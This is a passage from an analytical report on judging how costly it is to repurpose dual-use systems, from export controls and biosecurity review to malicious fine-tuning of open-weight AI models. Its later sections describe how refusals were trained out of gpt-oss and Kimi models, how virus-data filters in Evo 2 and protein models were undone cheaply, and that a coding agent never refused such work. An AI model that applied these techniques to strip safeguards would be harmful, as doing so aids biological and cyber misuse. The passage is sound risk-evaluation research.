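Japan's catch-all export rule dates from 2002 and gives sellers more specific instructions. They check the intended use and the buyer against set criteria, and the economy ministry publishes a list of foreign organisations whose involvement in weapons programmes it cannot rule out. Exports to a group of trusted countries are exempt. These specifics make the duty easier to carry out, but they also help a buyer who takes care to stay off the list.

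### How often the EU uses its catch-all

In 2024, EU member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use trade and refused 487 transactions worth €0.2 billion, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). That is one refusal for every 38 individual licences, the type that covers one exporter and one recipient. The Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) attributes the refusals to security risks in the end use, so even here the buyer's plans were decisive.

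Catch-all cases are a tiny part of this trade. The report puts licences for "other/non-listed items" at €3.2 billion, but that figure combines catch-all licences with licences under national control measures. The EU's reporting guidelines, which appear in Respectus' *EU - Dual-use Regulation 2021/821*, list the two separately. Adding up the country figures that the European Commission published alongside the report gives a total for each.

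| 2024 | Number | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All authorisations and notifications | 133,470 | €77.6 billion |
| Individual export licences | 18,549 | €24 billion |
| Licences under national control measures | 223 | About €2.95 billion |
| Catch-all licences for unlisted items | 161 | About €263 million |
| Refusals, listed and unlisted items together | 487 | €0.2 billion |

More than nine-tenths of the €3.2 billion therefore comes from national measures, mainly in France and Spain. The catch-all itself accounts for about a third of one per cent of authorised trade. The Commission does not divide the 487 refusals between listed and unlisted items, so these figures don't show how many sales the catch-all stopped. They also don't include sales that sellers themselves refused because a customer seemed suspicious.

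The country figures offer some evidence that the suspicion trigger matters. Member states that have it, counting Belgium, issued 112 of the 161 catch-all licences but only about a third of the EU's individual licences. A duty to act on suspicion could explain this by bringing more cases to the authorities. The evidence is weak because the Czech Republic alone issued 48 of the 112, and some states changed their laws between 2024 and the 2026 survey. Germany also issued more individual licences than any other member state but reported no catch-all licences, which may be due more to how it counts them than to what its exporters do.

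### Algorithms, training data and models

These rules are hard to apply to AI models because a hospital, a shop and an army may all use the same model. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, examined in 2026 how export controls apply to AI models. Officials may treat a model, its algorithms or its training data as either software or technology, which here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product.

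Software is controlled if a list describes it, or if someone "specially designed or modified" it to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Technology is controlled only if it is "required" for a controlled item to reach the performance that put the item on the list. If neither test is met, the catch-all may still cover a transfer for weapons of mass destruction or for a military end use in a country under a UN arms embargo.

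SIPRI suggests looking for evidence of intended use at each stage of development. Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely count as "required", even when the finished model is subject to export controls. Training data reveals more, because somebody has to select, sort and label images before most models can learn from them, and those choices reflect what the developer wants the model to do. Many arms makers label their own data or commission a data set for a particular product, which is more revealing than general-purpose data would be. The finished model and the system it goes into may show the intended use even more clearly.

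Labels are good evidence of intent when the harmful task differs from the benign one. A data set that distinguishes types of tank was probably not made for mountain rescue. But the Zagreb drone looks for people, and a weapon aimed at individuals would need data with the same label, "person". The evidence is therefore weakest for systems whose benign function is already most of what an attacker needs, and these often take the least work to convert. Labelled data also reduces that work, because someone who obtains a ready-made set of tank images doesn't have to collect and label them. An evaluator could estimate the hours saved, but export law doesn't require it.

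The law is also vague about which uses of AI should cause concern. SIPRI finds clear guidance for weapons of mass destruction but no agreement on which other military and security uses are too dangerous. It suggests that governments name the uses that should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons, and extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users. It also suggests adding sensitive technologies such as facial recognition to control lists, which is closer to the first view.

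### When there is no buyer

This approach assumes that somebody places an order, but the developer of an open-weight model may never learn who downloaded it. EU law counts making software available electronically to people outside the EU as an export, so a university that posts a person-following module online could in principle be an exporter. It would still have no end user or stated purpose to check.

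Export controls generally exempt software and information in the public domain, as SIPRI notes. The exemption extends to the US catch-all, which covers only items subject to the export regulations, and these generally exclude publicly available material. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) found that the few American controls on AI software applied only to closed-weight models, whose developers don't release the parameters. The exemption protects open science, and a ban on copying something already on thousands of computers would be hard to enforce. But it also means that buyer checks end at publication, when the number of possible users becomes unlimited.

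A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can keep checking its buyers after the sale, which a drone maker can't easily do. A company that installs the model on a customer's machines loses that advantage. How much evidence an evaluator can get about buyers therefore depends on how the model is released, regardless of what the model can do.

### What sellers can find out

Even when there is a buyer, the seller may learn very little about them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drone maker receives 10,000 orders a year and 20 of them come from people who plan harm. A red flag appears in half of the harmful orders and in 2% of the innocent ones. The maker would flag about 210 orders, of which 10 are harmful. The check is useful because a flagged order has about a 1 in 21 chance of being harmful, compared with 1 in 500 for all orders. But it delays about 200 innocent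 orders and misses half of the harmful ones, and a buyer who has read the published guidance will avoid the obvious flags.

Resale makes it harder to judge the buyer and the intended use. Some governments inspect exported military equipment at its destination. The United States has done so since 1990, and more European states have started in the past decade, though Nonproliferation eLearning warns of political sensitivities and limited resources. Inspection is less useful for software, because an inspector who can count drones in a warehouse can't count the copies someone has made of a program.

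Software transfers are also hard for authorities to detect. SIPRI points out that authorities may need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation, and that some companies and researchers don't realise they are exporters. In 2024 the EU had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering dual-use controls. Member states carried out 1,353 compliance audits and reported 270 infringements, up from 192 the year before. The rise in infringements could reflect better enforcement, more violations or both.

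A more basic objection is that buyer checks don't measure the system. If the same rescue service orders a sealed drone and one with software that any owner can rewrite, it gets the same answer for both, though the second is far easier to convert. This difference matters if the service later sells a drone or has one stolen. Licensing officials also have to consider it. Under the American drone rule, they must refuse a licence if the export would make a "material contribution" to the spread of certain drones or rockets. One factor they weigh is how significant the item would be, so they have to estimate how much work it would save the buyer.

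Defenders of the second view reply that no other control adapts to uses that nobody foresaw. They add that control lists are slow to change. The EU's 2024 update, which brought in decisions the international regimes had made in 2023, took effect in November 2024, and by then the Commission was already proposing ways to control items held up by disagreement in those regimes. A catch-all control can work within days. In the United States, for example, an official can tell an exporter orally that a sale needs a licence and confirm it in writing within two working days. When the United States relaxed its endurance limits for drones in August 2026, its buyer-based controls still applied to the aircraft that had become easier to export.

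The reply is convincing for new products and new methods of conversion, since officials do not have to predict either, but it is less convincing for new kinds of harm. The main EU catch-all covers weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses under embargo, so a stalker, a criminal gang or an army in a country without an embargo can fall outside it, however suspicious the order looks. An evaluator, unlike a customs officer, can consider any buyer and any harm. Evidence about the buyer helps the evaluator choose the actor in C(s, a, h) and judge how likely that actor is to try, but the evaluator still has to examine the system to find the value of C.

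## Third view: have experts review the work before release

Buyer checks fail for a design that anyone can download, because nobody has to place an order. Supporters of a third view want specialists to examine the work before release, while the developer can still remove a detail, delay the release or cancel it. They argue that people who know a field well can often foresee how someone might misuse a new result, even if no control list covers it and it has no buyers yet. Biology is the best place to test this argument, since American scientists and officials have spent more than twenty years writing and revising rules for such reviews.

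### Biology's experiments of concern

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, named seven kinds of experiment that informed colleagues should discuss before anyone carries them out or publishes them in full. The seven included experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to drugs, help it spread or let it infect new species.

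Reviewers could use the list to pick out experiments, but it gave them no way to judge how easily someone could misuse the results. A federal advisory board on biosecurity proposed a test for that in 2007. Research was of concern if experts could reasonably expect it to yield something that could be "directly misapplied" to threaten public health, farming, the environment or national security. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) quotes a later, plainer US definition, which covers work that someone could misuse "with no, or only minor, modification".

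Both phrases roughly describe how much time or money repurposing would take, because they exclude work that an attacker would first have to develop much further. But neither has a threshold in hours or dollars for what counts as minor.

The US policy of 2024 put dual-use research of concern in Category 1 and work that could give a pathogen greater potential to cause a pandemic in Category 2. Category 2 projects also needed approval from a committee at the Department of Health and Human Services. Funded teams had to follow a plan to reduce the risk and report on it once a year for Category 1 and twice a year for Category 2, according to COGR, an association of American research institutions. The policy required formal review only for listed agents, toxins and experimental outcomes, though researchers were supposed to watch for other dangers too.

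### What the 2025 order changed

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that could give a pathogen new or stronger harmful properties. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, more than fourteen months after the order. It also supersedes the federal policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017.

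The new policy bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also have significant negative consequences for society. Most of the outcomes, such as weakening a vaccine or changing which species a pathogen infects, would have been familiar to the 2004 committee. The committee wanted such experiments to be reviewed, but the government now refuses to fund them.

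Review still applies to "potential" cases, where one of the outcomes could occur. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal qualifies. If it may, they write a first analysis of risks and benefits with a panel of at least five specialists at their institution. If an agency then wants to fund the proposal, a full assessment must go to a single federal review body. That body should normally answer within 90 days, and it may audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose researchers said the rules did not apply. An institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years over violations.

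An experiment "has the potential" for one of the outcomes if people with relevant expertise would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. The rule depends on expert forecasts, so its results can be no more consistent than those forecasts.

The policy has been in force since July, but the review system is being set up in stages. The federal review body was due by 18 October and agencies' guidance by 17 November, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to form their panels. The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review body exist. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main US funder of medical research, keeps flagged projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. There are 40 such projects, about half of them on tuberculosis,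 according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

The same article quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, as saying that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) also reports that some supporters of tighter regulation find the wording vague. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objects to the bans themselves and expects them to weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

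The new definition is less useful than the old one for measuring how hard a system is to repurpose. It has no counterpart to "only minor modification", and it covers a virus that escapes by accident as well as one that somebody releases on purpose. Both possibilities are good reasons to worry about a virus, but someone evaluating drones would learn little from them about how much work an attacker still has to do.

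### Tucker's criteria

American biology rules apply to particular experiments. In *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*, the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker (2012) proposed a framework for assessing the risks of whole technologies, including emerging ones, and choosing how to govern them. Contributors to the book applied it to fourteen contemporary cases. Most of the framework's criteria have a rough counterpart in C(s, a, h).

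| Criterion | Question for the analyst | Counterpart in repurposing cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ease of misuse | How much skill and knowledge does misuse take? | Skill and time |
| Accessibility | Can the actor get the equipment, software and information? | Money, equipment and the routes open to the actor |
| Magnitude | How much harm could misuse do? | The harm threshold |
| Imminence | How soon could someone manage it? | The date of the estimate |
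| Governability | Could governments or professional bodies control it? | None |

An analyst applies the criteria in two stages. The first is to rate the technology on ease of misuse, accessibility, magnitude and imminence, and to judge the overall risk from these ratings. If the risk is low, monitoring is enough. If it is higher, the analyst considers governability, which depends on factors such as whether the technology is mainly equipment or information, how fast it is changing and how many countries already have it. Governability helps determine the mix of binding law, voluntary guidelines and professional norms. It makes sense to leave it to the second stage, because being hard to control doesn't make a technology less dangerous.

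The first stage's ratings of high, medium and low are a weak fit for robots because they tend to average over separate obstacles, while a conversion fails if the actor lacks a single essential part. For example, a drone's frame and software might be cheap and easy to alter, but the drone might also need one sensor that a small group can't buy or replace. An analyst might reasonably rate it "medium" on accessibility and "high" on ease of misuse, even though that group couldn't repurpose it without finding another way.

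Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, objects more broadly to how people usually estimate dual-use potential. They multiply the size of the benefits and harms by their likelihood, which he argues neglects the social setting in which people use the science. The same person-following code may be of little use to a police force that already has its own, but very useful to a group that has none.

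### The drug-discovery model that ran in reverse

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that designs medicines, produced the best-known demonstration of misuse in AI research. Its machine-learning program proposed new molecules and avoided those it predicted to be toxic. After being invited to speak at a conference about how such software might be misused, the company's researchers changed the program to favor toxic molecules instead and ran it. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, reported that it proposed 40,000 candidate toxic molecules. The run took less than six hours and required only "a couple tweaks", according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022).

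That is nearly two molecules a second, so this step took the company very little computing. But the company already owned the program, had data on toxicity and employed people who knew how to use both. Someone starting without them would have to spend time and money getting them, in addition to the six hours.

The candidates were also only predictions. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, and their experiment gives no estimate of how many a chemist could make, how many would be as toxic as predicted or what the work would cost. If finding a candidate takes a tenth of the effort of making a chemical weapon (an invented figure), a program that removes that effort still leaves the other nine-tenths. The experiment measured the effort needed for one step in a conversion, and reports that treat it as the effort needed to make a weapon are wrong. Von Csefalvay (2022) was sceptical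 for another reason, pointing out in *A different shade of grey* that the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents.

The case offers some support for expert review. These researchers worked with the program every day but tried this only after an outside invitation. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how they then quickly saw the danger, presented it at the Swiss conference and briefed the White House science office. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) calls the paper a "wake-up call" for others in the field. A routine review could have raised the question without waiting for a conference. But the company got its answer by running the program, and a panel that only discussed the idea might have overestimated the time required by weeks or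 months.

Current US biology policy would probably not have covered the experiment. The policy concerns biological agents and toxins of biological origin, and it doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new agents, unless a foreign person or institution of concern is involved. The rules apply once a project plans to create the agent in a laboratory. Exempting computational work makes some sense if most of the difficulty lies in the laboratory, but nobody is required to publish an estimate of how much of the difficulty lies there.

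### A risk matrix for robotics

Robotics has no comparable review to reform. Righetti and Boulanin point out in their January 2026 proposal that the preprint servers for biology and medicine screen papers for biosecurity and health risks before posting them, while the server roboticists use has no such screening. Researchers also have no incentive to assess the risks before they upload code or speak at a conference, and few engineering degrees cover the subject.

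They would have roboticists begin with how likely misuse is. The maturity of the work matters, because a tested software package takes less effort to misuse than a theoretical paper. So does the form of dissemination. A public code repository reaches more people than a paper in a subscription journal, and a compiled library with few functions is harder to alter than source code. The third consideration is the expertise a misuser would need. Open code may be nearly useless even to a specialist if nobody has tested or documented it. Combining these considerations, Righetti and Boulanin rate drone flight-control software as riskier than an open-source surgical robot, since it is easier to misuse directly and lets a machine do harm over a wider area. (Ukrainian drone makers already use open-source flight software in attack drones.)

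These factors are essentially the resources someone would need to get, modify and misuse the work, which is very close to repurposing cost. But the proposal doesn't give a way to measure them. It describes do-it-yourself mobile weapons as "within the reach of any motivated individual or group", with no figure for time, money or failure rate. That may be true of some weapons, but a claim about every motivated individual needs a harm threshold and some trials.

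The reviewer then estimates how severe the harm would be, including who would suffer it, how widely and for how long. The reviewer scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 each, then multiplies the two scores to find the harm's place in an example matrix.

| Likelihood | Low severity (1) | Medium severity (2) | High severity (3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low (1) | 1, low risk | 2, low risk | 3, medium risk |
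| Medium (2) | 2, low risk | 4, medium risk | 6, high risk |
| High (3) | 3, medium risk | 6, high risk | 9, high risk |

The key printed with the matrix disagrees with some of these labels. It puts scores of 1 to 3 in the low band, 4 to 6 in the medium band and 6 to 9 in the high band. A score of 3 is therefore medium in the matrix but low in the key, and a 6 can be medium or high. This affects four of the nine cells. The inconsistency is easy to correct, but it matters because a low score may require no action, while a medium score requires measures to reduce the risk.

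Even with corrected labels, multiplying ranks can give the same score to modules with very different expected harm. Consider a module with a 1% chance of a misuse that injures 1,000 people, and another with a 30% chance of a misuse that injures five. A reviewer could fairly score the first as low likelihood and high severity, and the second as the reverse. Both then get a 3, although the expected number of injuries is 10 for the first and 1.5 for the second.

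Reviewers can still use the matrix to start a discussion, and the proposal is strongest on what should follow. A developer can accept the risk, avoid it by not publishing, reduce it, or pass it on by alerting colleagues or governments. Developers can reduce the risk in many ways without withholding the work completely. For example, they can remove problematic details, release parts in stages, give access only to identified users or publish a less capable version. Righetti and Boulanin also suggest that the field agree on its own risk levels, as biologists have done for laboratories, and that somebody keep a record of real misuse. That record would let reviewers check their forecasts, which they can rarely do now.

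### How far reviewers agree

Even a well-designed form is of limited use if the result depends on who fills it in. The most famous case came in late 2011, after two teams had submitted papers on H5N1 bird-flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. In December the biosecurity board that had written the 2007 test recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. At the end of March 2012 the board considered revised manuscripts and voted in favor of publishing both, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

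A reversal within four months looks bad for expert judgement, but the board had learned more in between. The authors had clarified their results, and members had heard more about how the work could help countries watch for dangerous strains. The split vote is better evidence of a reliability problem, because eighteen people with the same papers and briefings still disagreed by two to one. The timing was a further weakness. By then the experiments were over, and the only thing left to change was the text. (The Dutch government also made Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his manuscript to the journal, so his paper had to pass a test from the first view as well.)

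Greene and colleagues measured agreement more directly. In 2021 they recruited 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students, and gave each person descriptions of up to four real projects from iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology. Reviewers answered questions adapted from official US guidance, rated each project's overall risk from 1 to 5, and chose which of eight safety measures to recommend. Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project.

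For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. The experts' ratings varied as much as the students'. When the researchers asked the experts what share of current synthetic biology could be dual-use research of concern, their answers ranged from 3% to 100%.

Two experts who had read the same project agreed, on average, on about 60% of the eight measures, which is close to the rate expected by chance. The average expert recommended 2.43 of the eight measures, or about 30%. Two people who each recommended 30% of them at random would both say yes to a given measure about 9% of the time and both say no about 48% of the time, so they would agree about 58% of the time. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that knowing one expert's recommendations would help very little in predicting another's.

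The project that the experts rated least risky on average, at 1.6 out of 5, is just as worrying. It aimed to make a fungus better at killing cockroaches, partly by helping it evade their immune systems. Yet the competition's organisers regard it as a near miss and later added new rules on gain-of-function projects. The two judgements are hard to reconcile, though the organisers could be the ones who were wrong, since no one has an independent measure of the true risk.

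Disagreement among individual experts also affects panels. Under the 2026 US policy, an institutional panel must have at least five members. Two of eight experts wanted to stop a project that used insects to deliver protective viruses to crops. If that proportion is typical of experts, a randomly chosen panel of five has a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of including nobody who would stop the project. One expert in eight wanted to stop a project to make psilocybin, a hallucinogen under study as a treatment for mental illness. On the same assumption, the chance rises to 51%.

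Greene and colleagues give good reasons to expect less disagreement in practice. Unlike the reviewers in the study, real reviewers can talk to each other and question the applicants. The projects were also deliberately borderline, and experts might agree much more about obviously safe or dangerous ones. The sample was small. But borderline cases most need a reviewer, and a search drone that can follow a person is surely one.

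### Changing a release without an exact score

Defenders of review can accept most of this and reply that the main purpose of a review is to make someone look for misuse while the work is still easy to change, not to produce a score. Two teams took precautions without needing to know whether the risk was a 3 or a 4. The student team behind the crop project discussed dual use with local biosafety experts, then redesigned the project with safety in mind and consulted the organisers on how to communicate it. Urbina and colleagues withheld details of their method.

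The best-known software example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company initially withheld the trained weights of the larger versions because it feared people would mass-produce convincing false text, such as fake product reviews. It released the largest version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) observes that AI researchers debated the decision using ideas from computer security. In that field, publishing a flaw often helps because the software's owner can then repair it. A drone that follows people may have no such repair, since anyone who might be followed would have to defend themselves.

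These examples show that review can change what people release. They don't show that the changes made misuse much harder, because nobody compared the difficulty before and after. Withholding the source code for a person-following module might delay a hobbyist by several months but a specialist firm by only a week.

Greene and colleagues recommend that assessment forms require reviewers to state what could be harmed and how. A form for robots could also ask who would misuse the system, which layers that person would have to change and how many hours the release would save them. If one reviewer estimates 20 hours and another estimates 400, they at least know what they disagree about. For an AI model, they could settle the disagreement through malicious fine-tuning, in which an evaluator acts as the adversary and records the time and resources the attempt took.

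## Fourth view: attempt the conversion and report the cost

Supporters of a fourth view want evaluators to settle disagreements between reviewers by attempting the conversion before release and recording what it required. They reason that people will modify a system once they have it, so testing it only as supplied doesn't cover the version a hostile user would soon be using.

The original and converted versions can differ a great deal. Before OpenAI released its open-weight language model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested it on long-form questions about creating biological threats (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The version meant for the public scored zero because it refused to answer. After the team trained it further, it beat the human experts, who scored about 20%.

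Outsiders have removed those refusals too. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since the release.

### OpenAI's attempt on its own model

Wallace and colleagues, who introduced the term malicious fine-tuning for this kind of test, first described an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This adversary could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, so the release would give it something it lacked.

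The team trained the larger version of the model, gpt-oss-120b, in two ways. Anti-refusal training rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Domain training was meant to improve its skill in biology and cybersecurity, and had it work on specialist biology problems with a web browser and practise on 264 hacking puzzles. Both kinds of training relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns the model a good score as it attempts tasks. OpenAI also tracks the risk that a model could improve itself, but the team left this out because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level.

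OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below High. For biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an adversary might get from a closed model by tricking it. It also compared gpt-oss in biology with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

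Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. The table shows how the fine-tuned model did on the harmful skills.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
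| Long-form questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | No comparison |
| Break-ins on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | No comparison |

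Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and from the browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the original model had never refused those tasks and the fine-tuned one did not use the browser 74% of the time. The fine-tuned model failed for more general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning promising approaches too soon. The team tried several other ways to raise the hacking scores, but none added more than four percentage points.

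An adversary can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That may be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws. On a live network, if each attempt carried a 1% risk of discovery (an invented figure), 367 attempts would carry a risk of more than 97%.

The team concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available but would not substantially advance it. OpenAI took this into account when deciding to release the model.

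### METR's review and the missing threshold

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was one of the outside groups that reviewed the method before OpenAI ran the final experiments. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight, including five urgent ones.

Some of the advice made the test harder to pass. METR paid special attention to ProtocolQA because o3 had already beaten human experts on OpenAI's other three biology tests, so the ProtocolQA result might determine whether a model counted as High. OpenAI added training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA. It also corrected an earlier version of the test that had overestimated performance, then reran all the models.

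METR counts the sixth urgent recommendation as only partly addressed. It had asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. This is a serious gap because readers can see the fine-tuned model's scores but can't tell how close they are to the threshold. In terms of C(s, a, h), OpenAI described the actor in reasonable detail but did not disclose the harm threshold.

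The review had its own limits. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions did not change. It could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider actors with more resources than the assumed adversary, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes it for others to use.

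### Biological models and the price of undoing a filter

Since late 2025, researchers have made similar attempts on open-weight models that learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Some developers leave dangerous viruses out of the training data so that their models perform badly on them. The researchers wanted to know what it takes to restore that performance.

Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, has received the most attention. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) measured fine-tuning time in hours on an H100, an AI chip that rents for roughly $4 an hour. After 0.72 hours of fine-tuning, or about $3 of computing, Evo 2 could predict the sequences of a virus species it had not trained on as well as harmless sequences, provided it had trained on close relatives of that species. When it had trained only on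 more distant relatives, far longer fine-tuning helped only a little in one virus family and not significantly in another.

A second test measured how well the model's scores for mutations matched laboratory measurements. Raising the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164 took 28.9 hours, or about $116. The new correlation was close to that of a model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. Wei and colleagues still call this result modest and don't consider the tested model readily exploitable.

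They also found a second method that required no fine-tuning. They read the model's internal states with a simple statistical tool and reached a correlation of 0.159 on a closely related test. An evaluator who had tried only fine-tuning would have overestimated the resources needed for the conversion.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on four H100s and had less success. They tested whether the model could predict which mutations would help a virus outside its training data escape immunity. It scored 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5 and a specialised public tool scores 0.8. On viruses held back for testing, it did not predict sequences significantly better than a control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria.

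In March 2026 Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, largely repeated that work in a weekend with the help of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Luca Righetti (of the research group GovAI, not the roboticist), Lukosiute and Black, describes the attempt, which cost about $760. The agent never refused. The model improved greatly on the viruses it trained on, but its gain on unseen ones was again not statistically significant. Black, an expert, had needed several weeks for the original work. That comparison somewhat overstates the agent's contribution, because by 2026 another team had published fine-tuning code that Black did not have.

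None of these attempts could show how much performance the filter had removed, because no outsider had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, solved this by training their own protein models in several sizes, with and without viral data. They counted a filtered model as recovered when fine-tuning raised its score to that of its unfiltered twin. For their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, full recovery on the most expensive test cost between $47 and $79 in computing. At the same rate, a model of 650 million parameters cost about $15 and one of 150 million between $1 and $1.50. The cost rises steeply with size, but almost anyone could afford to recover even the largest model.

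Those dollar figures cover only computing. The actor also needs the right data and somebody who knows how to train a model, which for many people would cost far more than $79. The figures also aren't tied to a harm threshold. Maiwald and colleagues measured the cost of returning a model to unfiltered performance, which it can reach without being much use to an attacker. Their results are therefore good evidence about the filter but weaker evidence about how dangerous the converted model would be.

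### Few developers report such tests

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a malicious fine-tuning test before release. Later examples are hard to find. The framework by Tse and colleagues (November 2026) treats worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before open release. Some of its contributors work at Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. The framework's account of the GLM-5.3 release describes vetted security partners trying the model first and Z.AI publishing the weights after safety evaluations, but it mentions no fine-tuning test.

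Proposals for such tests are easier to find than results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a form on which developers would tick a box if testing confirmed that fine-tuning could bypass the safeguards, then state the effort required. In biology, more than 100 researchers have endorsed safety testing before release, but developers have done it for fewer than 2.5% of models, according to Righetti and colleagues.

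Outsiders have done some of this work after release. *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-drafted news digest and therefore a weak source, describes an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One tester reportedly used less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work to cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% while preserving its core capabilities. Publishing such a result can warn the public and inform the next release, but Moonshot could no longer recall the weights.

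### From "we failed" to "others will fail"

A successful conversion is strong evidence about the cost of conversion. OpenAI's staff removed the refusals from gpt-oss, so doing that costs no more than they spent. Their failure to push the model past o3 on most tests is harder to interpret, because it shows only that the methods they tried did not work. Current tests can reveal that a system is dangerous, but the machine-learning professor David Krueger says they "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

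A failed attempt to convert the system is some evidence that it is hard to convert, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the evaluators were to find a route if there was one. Suppose that, before the test, there is an even chance that some route to the harm threshold exists within the adversary's budget. If the evaluators would find an existing route 80% of the time, their failure lowers that chance to 17%. If they would find it only 30% of the time, their failure lowers the chance only to 41%. They could estimate their success rate by trying their methods on a system that somebody else has already converted, without first looking up how it was done.

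There are several reasons to think that OpenAI's success rate was well below 100%, some of which Wallace and colleagues list. Their training data was fairly small and did not cover every skill, and they gave the model only basic tools. They also did not restore the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, and those documents might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning could not.

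Time was also short. METR could suggest only what would fit into 14 business days, whereas an adversary can spend a year on a model after release. Outside evaluators may have even less time. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, so anyone who wanted to start and finish a fine-tuning study between those dates would have had eleven days. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents a joint test by the British and American government institutes.

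Evaluators are also outnumbered. If 20 hostile teams, all weaker than the evaluators, each had a 10% chance of finding a route and worked independently, there would be an 88% chance that at least one succeeded. Real teams read the same papers and make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. But only one team has to succeed if it then posts the converted model for the others to download.

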